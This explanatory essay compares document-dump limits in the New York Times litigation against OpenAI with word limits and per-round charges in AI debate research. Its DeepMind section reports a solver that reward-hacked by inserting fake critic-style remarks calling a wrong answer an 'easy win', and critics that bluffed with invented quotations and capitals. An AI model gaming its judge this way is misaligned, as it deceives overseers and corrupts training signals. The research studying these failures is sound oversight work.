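She considered the burden on OpenAI minimal because it had already spent months preparing the whole sample. She took users' privacy seriously but found it adequately protected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the confidentiality order.

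OpenAI replied that removing a name doesn't make a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances less private. It may also fail to hide who the person is. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users, and two Times reporters identified one of them. Wang had also refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs, which the Times said were covered by reporters' privilege. OpenAI complained that its users were getting less protection than the Times.

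The precedents gave OpenAI some support. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a federal appeals court held that a judge should have limited disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations to the relevant ones. In *Nichols v. Noom*, a New York judge ordered a weight-loss company to use search terms on its users' chats instead of producing all of them. Wang said *Noom* was different because all the logs in her case were relevant.

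On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, found her orders neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He thought the users had a weaker privacy interest than the people in *Rajaratnam*, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome discovery.

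OpenAI had relied on a part of Rule 26 that requires a judge to limit discovery if a party can obtain it in a less burdensome way. But the rule refers to obtaining it from "some other source", and OpenAI was proposing a different way of searching the same source. Stein's ruling therefore leaves magistrate judges free to choose either filter, and one who adopted OpenAI's proposal in a similar case would probably also be upheld.

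The result is almost the reverse of *Lawson*, where Spirit didn't have to hand over its unsorted documents. Spirit's files contained customers' secrets, while OpenAI had removed identifying details from its logs. OpenAI also needed the irrelevant logs for its defence.

### Random sampling as a limit on volume

Random sampling reduces the volume without letting either side choose what to leave out. Because every document is equally likely to be selected, the share of relevant documents in the sample is an unbiased estimate of their share in the whole collection. This isn't true of a sample that one party picks, like the tapes in *Zubulake*. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the 20 million conversations as randomly sampled.

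The necessary size depends on how rare the relevant material is. Under Cochran's formula, which the judge in *Concord* used, the sample size is

n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

where p is the expected share, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To measure a share of 0.006 percent to within a tenth of its value takes about 6.4 million conversations. For a share of 0.001 percent it takes about 38 million, so 20 million would be more than enough in one case and too few in the other.

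The table uses the lower share and assumes that the relevant conversations are spread evenly over 24 months.

| Sample size | Relevant conversations expected | Expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200, give or take 28 | 8, give or take 6 |
| 120 million | 1,200, give or take 68 | 50, give or take 14 |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000, give or take 232 | 583, give or take 47 |

Both sides had a point about the sample size. Twenty million conversations are enough to estimate reasonably well how often ChatGPT reproduced articles overall. But if the true share is near the bottom of the publishers' range, the monthly counts would be too small to reveal most trends.

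Sampling is much worse at finding rare documents. Suppose a collection contains 10 decisive documents and the court allows a random sample of 1 percent. Each decisive document has a 99 percent chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 10 is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one would require sampling about 26 percent of the collection, or 95 percent if there were only one decisive document.

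Whether a sample is enough therefore depends on what the parties are trying to prove. The publishers' damages and the effect of ChatGPT on the market for their articles depend largely on how often it copies them, which a sample can measure. The warehouse supervisor needs one particular memo, which a sample might miss.

### How the filtering continued

Wang's order prevented OpenAI from choosing which conversations to produce, but OpenAI still prepared the files. On 15 December 2025 it produced the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before fact discovery closed. These details come from a motion for sanctions filed in July by the News Plaintiffs (2026), who complain that the second version still hid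 some of their own names and web domains.

The publishers also object that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. This does little harm if the missing conversations are typical, but a user who got around a paywall might be more likely than others to delete the conversation. Suppose the original sample held 1,200 relevant conversations and 400 of them were among the 2 million replaced. If the substitutes resembled the remaining conversations, they would contain about 89 relevant ones, and the total would fall to about 890. That error of 310 is more than four times the margin of error from random sampling, and a larger sample with the same problem wouldn't correct it.

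On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles. Logs from that period could well contain more copying. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million logs as "recently discovered".

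The publishers allege that OpenAI had known about 78 million ChatGPT conversations for years. They say an OpenAI witness testified in April 2026 that the company had collected those conversations and removed identifying details by June 2023, and that it had tools to search them. If so, the publishers accepted a smaller sample partly because of claims about cost and difficulty that they couldn't check. In May, OpenAI told them that the 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on a computer it had set up for inspecting its training data. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either disclosed the conversations without realising it or "buried the dataset in a previous production". Even if the disclosure was accidental, the publishers would formally have had evidence they didn't know about.

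The sanctions motion gives only the publishers' account, and its public version redacts much of the testimony. The publishers ask the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also called the disputed conduct routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

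The motion appears to be undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial.

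## Word limits and a price per round in AI debate experiments

A party to a lawsuit can hand over a million pages because no judge or jury has to read them. In AI debate, the judge reads everything the two debaters write, so limiting what they write also limits what the judge must read. Researchers at New York University set such limits in 2023 and also deducted a small fraction of a point from judges' scores for each extra round. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model and had to keep its critiques short, because a critic with no word limit learned to win almost every time. Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but neither team's main aim was to measure the effect of length.

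### Debating a story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for future AI systems that argue well. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a hard question about the story without seeing it. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, and each debater had to defend one of them.

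A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, or roughly 125 words, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software checked and highlighted quotations, so a debater could pick a misleading passage but not invent one. Together, the two debaters could reveal at most 500 characters of the story each round, or 1.8 percent of an average story.

After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to stop. The researchers left the number of rounds open so that every debater would expect that the opponent might get another chance to expose a lie. In earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues think the fixed ending may be part of the reason. But Parrish's judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so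 the difference in results can't be attributed to length alone.

For comparison, other judges dealt with a single expert, an arrangement the researchers call consultancy. The expert argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The expert had twice as much space per turn, so the maximum text per round was the same as in a debate.

### What another round costs the judge

The researchers scored each judge by the formula

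S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Suppose a judge continues twice and then gives the right answer 90 percent. The logarithm is −0.152 and the charge is 0.10, so the score is −0.252. If the judge had been 90 percent sure of the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score −3.422.

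The table leaves out the charge for extra rounds. The last column is the expected score for judges who are right exactly as often as they think they are.

| Final probability for the favoured answer | Score if it is right | Score if it is wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.08 |

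A judge who is 70 percent sure of an answer and expects the next round to leave him 90 percent sure of one answer or the other can raise his expected score from −0.88 to −0.47. That gain of 0.41 is much larger than the 0.05 deducted for each round. At 99 percent, even a round that settled the question completely would gain him only 0.08, and above about 99.5 percent, no further round would gain him enough to make up for the deduction.

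The points deducted for each round represent a real supervisor's limited time. If debates could go on indefinitely, the debaters might quote the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether a judge can decide without reading it. The university paid judges by the hour, and their scores affected only their place on a leaderboard.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. If debaters had also lost 0.05 points a round, one who expected to lose could have kept more points by losing sooner, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose, and the judge would have learned less. Michael and colleagues expected the judge's own per-round penalty to keep debaters brief anyway, because a debater who wasted a round might not get another.

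The rule is somewhat like the order in *Lawson*, which made the party that insisted on more material pay for it. Unlike Lawson, who wanted to win, the debate judge is only interested in getting the answer right.

### Fewer rounds, and judges who stopped too early

Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began and the set of participants had changed by then.

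Debates were also 68 percent as long as consultancies when measured in rounds, averaging 2.7 against 4.0. But debaters used more of their space in each round. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so the judge read perhaps 11 percent less text in a debate.

Single experts supplied more evidence than debaters, but their judges did worse. Verified quotation made up about 40 percent of the experts' text, compared with 27 percent for debaters, and by the end the experts had revealed 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent for debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, while a single expert has to back up everything with quotations. A higher share of verified quotation therefore does not guarantee a better decision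 if one side chooses all of it. When judges who heard a single expert got the answer wrong, the most common reason, in 52 percent of cases, was that they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert.

The researchers also read every debate in which the judge was wrong. One debate could have several causes of error.

| Cause of a wrong decision | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% |
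| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after a single round | 25% |
| The debaters didn't answer each other | 21% |
| The judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 4% |

Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so 25 percent is about six debates. Still, in a third of the errors, the judge stopped too soon, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded him.

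Overconfidence probably did more harm than the charge for continuing, since 0.05 is very little compared with what an uncertain judge could gain. Judges who were at least 95 percent sure after a debate were right only 88 percent of the time. A judge who reports 99 percent believes that another round could add at most 0.08 to his score. If he is really right 88 percent of the time, his average score before the charge is −0.81, so he has ten times as much to gain as he thinks. A price per round works only if judges can tell how uncertain they should be. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct answers more heavily. They did not test either remedy, or any charge other than 0.05.

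When GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote the arguments under the same limits, human judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 used only about a quarter of its quotation allowance, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. A tighter limit would not have helped, because GPT-4 was already supplying too little evidence.

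Michael and colleagues also compare debate with litigation. Critics of adversarial trials complain that differences in lawyers' skill affect the outcome, that parties surprise each other with evidence they kept secret, and that trials take too long. Using the same AI model on both sides would remove much of the difference in skill, and AI systems can write long debates far more cheaply than lawyers can conduct long trials. But if the judge is a person, cheap writing makes the length problem worse, because debaters can produce more text and the judge still needs as long to read each page.

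### Training a solver and a critic against a weaker judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) presented the first evidence that training models to debate makes their judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether such training also makes the model itself better at its task. They started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a common method in which a judge model scores another model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without giving better answers.

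They used competition mathematics problems, because software can check the final answers. The training did not use the right answers, which served only to measure what had happened. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two roles:

1. As the solver, it wrote a solution of any length.
2. As the critic, it saw the solution and wrote a critique.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers did not train during the contest. On its own it could solve about 67 percent of the problems. It read the solution and the critique and decided whether the solver's final answer was right. The researchers ran it eight times on each debate. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline there was no critic, and the judge saw only the solution.

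The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Its instructions stated the limit, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. This is a price on length more than a cap, and its effect depends on the rate. Suppose the limit is 100 words and each extra word costs 0.002. A critic that writes 150 words pays 0.10. If those 50 words win over one more of the eight verdicts, it gains 0.125 and comes out ahead. At 0.003 a word it would pay 0.15 and lose by it. (The rates are invented.)

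The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, which neither the judge nor the solver saw. The critic could check the solution at length and then hand over only its conclusion, much as a producing party can sort a million documents and hand over the 1,000 relevant ones. When the research group Arcadia Alignment ran debates without private reasoning in 2026, its critics often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real error, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

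### What happened without a limit

In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour longer arguments whatever their merit. The solver's accuracy also collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

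A party that dumps documents hopes the reader will miss something, whereas the critic benefits when the judge reads its many accusations. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any one false accusation 5 percent of the time, and a single accepted accusation is enough to reject a solution. If the accusations are independent, ten of them will defeat a correct solution 40 percent of the time, and twenty will defeat it 64 percent of the time. Real accusations aren't independent, and the researchers did not establish how the long critiques persuaded the judge, but the arithmetic shows how a large number of false accusations could lead even a fairly careful judge to reject a correct solution.

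Long arguments can also be harder to assess. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that language models with plain instructions ranked short arguments better than longer ones, and that worked examples or step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem. The judge in DeepMind's main experiments already reasoned step by step and was instructed to ignore persuasive language. These precautions may be enough for arguments that nobody has optimised against the judge, but they may not be enough against a critic in training, which gets thousands of attempts to learn what misleads the judge.

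### What the limits achieved

To measure how reliable the judge remained, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table applies the formula to 100 hypothetical solutions, 75 of them correct.

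| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Fooled by the solver | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Fooled by the critic | 5 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 30% | 0.13 |

The measure falls when either side fools the judge. In the baseline it declined steadily, while the solver's reward kept rising and its accuracy began to drop. The solver had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. In one example it answered a counting problem wrongly but added remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that this was an "easy win", and the judge accepted the answer. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training.

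When the critic was limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic, with word limits | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on a fallible judge and training on true answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but they warn that this is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The comparison rests on four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the figure for training on true answers comes from a single run.

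They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. With the baseline method, someone has to stop training at the right moment, and nobody can tell when that is on a task with no answer key. Debate took more training to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic.

Only the critic needed a word limit in these debates, and the solver never had one. The critic sees the solution before writing, but nobody answers the critic unless the researchers add another turn. Having an opponent seems to have limited the solver's padding, and a word limit did the same for the critic, which spoke last.

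Limits on the solver did not substitute for an opponent. In a separate test without a critic, the researchers made the solver write numbered steps, with a character limit on each, so that the judge could check the solution step by step. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They speculate that the format took up capacity that the model would otherwise have used for the mathematics.

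### What a short critique can still do

Some short critiques were what the researchers had hoped for. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a cubic equation had three positive roots at the minimum. The critic replied that the equation has only one real root there, so the solver's value is impossible. The judge ruled against the solver.

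Late in training, the critic also raised quibbles, such as that the problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority. When allowed 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the contest, although the solver's accuracy held up. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but training rewarded both for defeating the solver, and they ended up behaving the same way.

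Much worse behaviour appeared when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluff. It made up quotations from the solution, accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in capitals. The judge was easily swayed. A bluff takes very few words, so a word limit does little against one. Checking it takes effort, and the researchers had limited the judge's effort as well. (They made both changes to the judge at once, so it isn't clear how much harm came from the short verdicts.)

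Letting the solver reply, also under a word limit, made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was without a reply. The solver used its reply partly to shout back, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, a reply showed no benefit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about dishonest critics, because after training, users see only the solver's first answer. The critic's honesty doesn't matter as long as the critic makes the solver more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They worry more about the word limits. A limit strict enough to stop a critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle error, and the judge would then reward a wrong solution. They think a critic will learn to exploit the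 judge unless the rules restrict it, and they want to find a restriction with fewer drawbacks.

The main experiment shows no direct sign of this harm, though the concern is reasonable. If 50 words were often too few to explain an error, the run with 50-word critiques should have done worse than the run with 150, but the researchers report similar peaks and progress for all three limits. Perhaps most errors in competition problems take only a sentence or two to point out, or perhaps the extra words helped honest and misleading critiques about equally. With one run per limit, a difference of about a percentage point could also have gone unnoticed.

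Another of their tests suggests that words may not be the main obstacle. They trained a critic on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. They don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

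### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic can improve a judge's verdicts only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Their critic could agree with or attack the proposed answer. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges from the same developers, and compared debate with a single adviser that proposed and defended an answer.

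Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to check what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges mostly summarised the critic's argument. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

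The successful judges may not have been so careful either. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that judges in their stronger Qwen pairing reached the right verdict 87.5 percent of the time when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when it was wrong. Critics presumably err on harder problems, which explains part of the gap, but the researchers suspect that judges often rubber-stamp the critic. The high rates of checking in their paper can't rule this out because those rates cover only correct verdicts.

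The post also adds mathematics problems and compares each format with a shorter version. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Debate, critic's opening only | Debate with rebuttals | Adviser's answer only | Adviser with further speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
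| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.535 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
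| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.741 |

Rebuttals, half of them given by an opponent, changed the debate scores by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and lowered the score by 0.05 in the eighth. Extra speeches from a single adviser did more harm, lowering the score by between 0.07 and 0.11 in all three mathematics rows because the judge became more willing to accept wrong answers.

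One reader objected that macro-F1 gives a judge a higher score for dividing its verdicts evenly, which could inflate debate's results. When Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results as plain accuracy, debate's advantage over the adviser shrank from 14 points to 7.6 for the stronger Qwen pairing on code.

The finding on rebuttals appears to conflict with DeepMind's, where a reply helped the weakened judge. The difference is probably due to the critics. DeepMind's critics had learned to bluff in training, so the solver had false claims to correct. Elasky and colleagues used untrained critics that were free to agree with the solver, and these erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, which a solver who had given those answers had no reason to correct.

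Arcadia Alignment's results fit this explanation to some extent. Its researchers told critics never to concede. They imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Replies raised accuracy on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most persuasive critiques had almost no effect beyond that of an ordinary critic. The study covers only 28 questions.

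Another test checked whether debate helps merely because it uses more text. Solvers working alone got an extra thinking allowance equal to the longest critique and reply combined. Debate still did better on programming and logic, but on formal proofs the solver gained more from the extra thinking than from debate.

### Which experiments compare lengths

Most debate experiments limit length for practical reasons and never vary the limit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater three turns of 100 words so that human judges would keep paying attention. Those judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still not far above a coin toss. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3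 to 47.5 percent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after three fixed rounds. They were right 70.1 percent of the time with two debaters and 60.0 percent with a single adviser. These results show that short debates can help people, but a longer or shorter format might have worked better.

| Experiment | Limit or charge | Comparison of lengths |
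|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn, 0.05 points a round | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds | None |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 words a turn, three turns each | None |
| Kenton and colleagues, limits on critiques | 50, 100 or 150 words | Similar results at all three limits, but the critic dominated without one |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Word limits on critique and reply | Adding a reply helped |
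| Elasky and colleagues | With or without rebuttals | Almost no effect in debate |
| Arcadia Alignment | Extra thinking matched to the length of the debate | Debate did better on two of three kinds of task |

Only DeepMind's experiment compares word limits directly. Its most striking result, that the critic dominated when there was no limit, comes from preliminary runs outside the main comparison. The result is credible because the effect was so large, but it doesn't show where between 150 words and no limit the critic starts to dominate. No experiment in the table varies the price of a round.

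To better test DeepMind's worry about subtle errors, researchers could sort the wrong solutions by how many words a competent mathematician needs to explain the error. They could then train several critics at each limit, from 50 words to perhaps 1,000, and compare how often the judge catches the errors in each group. If short limits suppress good critiques, the 50-word critics should do worse on the errors that take longest to explain, even if their average matches that of the other critics. Researchers would also have to count long critiques of correct solutions against the critics with looser limits, because a judge that rejects every solution also catches every error.

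## Debate theory and limits on what the judge must read

The judges in these experiments read everything the debaters wrote, so the researchers kept debates short. In theory, a judge can correctly decide a debate of millions of steps after reading a tiny part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how small that part can be. The result assumes that the honest debater can find the right part to show the judge, which a debater with limited computing power may be unable to do. Two other methods are meant to solve that problem by restricting how delicate an argument may be, without restricting its length.

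### Twenty-three bits

Debate Query Complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, however long the debate, to decide a yes-or-no question correctly when the honest debater plays well. The judge can read bits from the debaters' messages or from the data in dispute, and can choose each one after seeing the last.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a million invoices add up to a certain total, and the other, Bob, says the total is wrong.

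1. Alice writes out the running total after every invoice.
2. Bob names one line where he says the addition is wrong.
3. The judge reads the previous total, the invoice and the new total on that line. If the addition is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

If Alice's final total is wrong, at least one line must contain an error. Bob has no error to point to if she has added correctly throughout.

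The theorem covers computations in which each step combines two bits into one. Bob needs log₂(s) bits to name one of s steps. The judge reads those bits and then three more, which are Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. The judge therefore never has to read more than

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, that is 20 + 3 = 23. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

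No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of a large input. A judge who reads k bits one at a time could reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places in total. If the input has a million bits and any of them might change the answer, the judge needs about 20 reads to be able to reach them all. Letting the judge look in random places and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three reads.

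Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 reads for a million-bit input, "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". This is slightly optimistic, because their formula gives about 43 if the number of computation steps is the square of the input's length, though 43 bits is still very little to read.

### Who reads the other million lines

Cross-examination reduces only the judge's reading, because Alice still has to write a million lines and Bob still has to check them. The method wouldn't work with a word limit on Alice, since she couldn't write out every step. Only Bob's message has to be short. Kenton and colleagues arrived at a similar arrangement in training, where they limited the critic's word count but not the length of the solver's first answer.

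In the earlier example of a million documents, a lawyer could likewise identify one damaging memo with about 20 bits, and a judge could read it in a minute. But the requesting party's lawyer, like Bob, has to find the problem first, and reading the whole production takes 20,000 hours. A method that requires very little work from the judge can still require far too much from the party that has to find the fault.

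The theory allows one limit on length. If a judge decides a debate by reading k bits, the debaters never need more than 2ᵏ rounds, because they can leave out any round the judge would never read. For 23 bits, that is about 8.4 million rounds. A cap at that level would do no harm, but the proof doesn't support a cap of three turns.

### When Bob can't find the fault

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob can always find a fault if there is one. Bob doesn't need that much power to check invoices, since an ordinary computer can redo a million additions, but he may need it when the version of an argument that people can check is too long for anyone to write out.

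*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an AI system that solves a problem in a million steps, each a shortcut it learned in training. Justifying each shortcut to a person would take another million steps, so the full justification would have a trillion. The debaters could try to avoid writing it by working in two stages. Alice writes out the million shortcuts, and Bob picks one. She then writes out the million steps that justify it, and he picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice writes two million steps in total.

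This fails if Bob can't tell which shortcut is wrong before he sees the justification. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows where the error is. In a version of the RSA-2048 example, Alice claims that the number is prime, divides all its possible factors into 100 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that a factor exists, but neither can find it. Bob has to guess which range contains it, and Alice then divides that range into another 100. Guessing correctly every time would amount to guessing the factor, so the judge, who reads very little, almost certainly reaches the wrong verdict.

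The post also considers letting Bob test Alice with a question whose answer he already knows. He could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no when the answer is yes, he has shown that she makes claims she can't support. This works for factoring, but for some other problems it is too hard for Bob to construct such a question. One reader objected that the fresh copy could reply "I don't know".

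### Estimating instead of finding

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version of the method, which dates from 2025. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the various parts are true. Alice then chooses a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a question small enough for a human judge. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she correctly identifies, and Bob loses the same number. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover all her earlier losses and more by catching one error late.

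In the example with 100 ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 99 percent chance of being true but a zero chance that all of them are true, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. If Alice knew which range held the factor, she could show he was wrong by 99 percentage points. Since she doesn't, she will probably choose a true claim, where he is wrong by only 1 point. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

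A dishonest Bob can give the same answer to an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that one is false but that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 1 percentage point on each claim, so Alice has little error to expose in any of them.

The method therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When a conclusion needs all 100 parts to be true, ρ is 100, because changing the probability of each part by 1 percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by 100 points. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective and the conclusion is that most studies find it effective, ρ is about 4.

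If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all the questions it raises, she can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, Bob can use computing power comparable to hers to keep her average reward lower. But the method rejects a true conclusion if every argument she has for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake because they can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one.

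The proof is less reassuring in practice than it might seem. It covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. Its limit on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each claim. That factor is about a billion for 10 parts and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so each claim can have only a few parts. Three of the present authors also found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version's main theorem.

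### Objecting to a delicate claim

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can object that Alice's conclusion depends too delicately on its parts. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one part at random and the debate continues on it.

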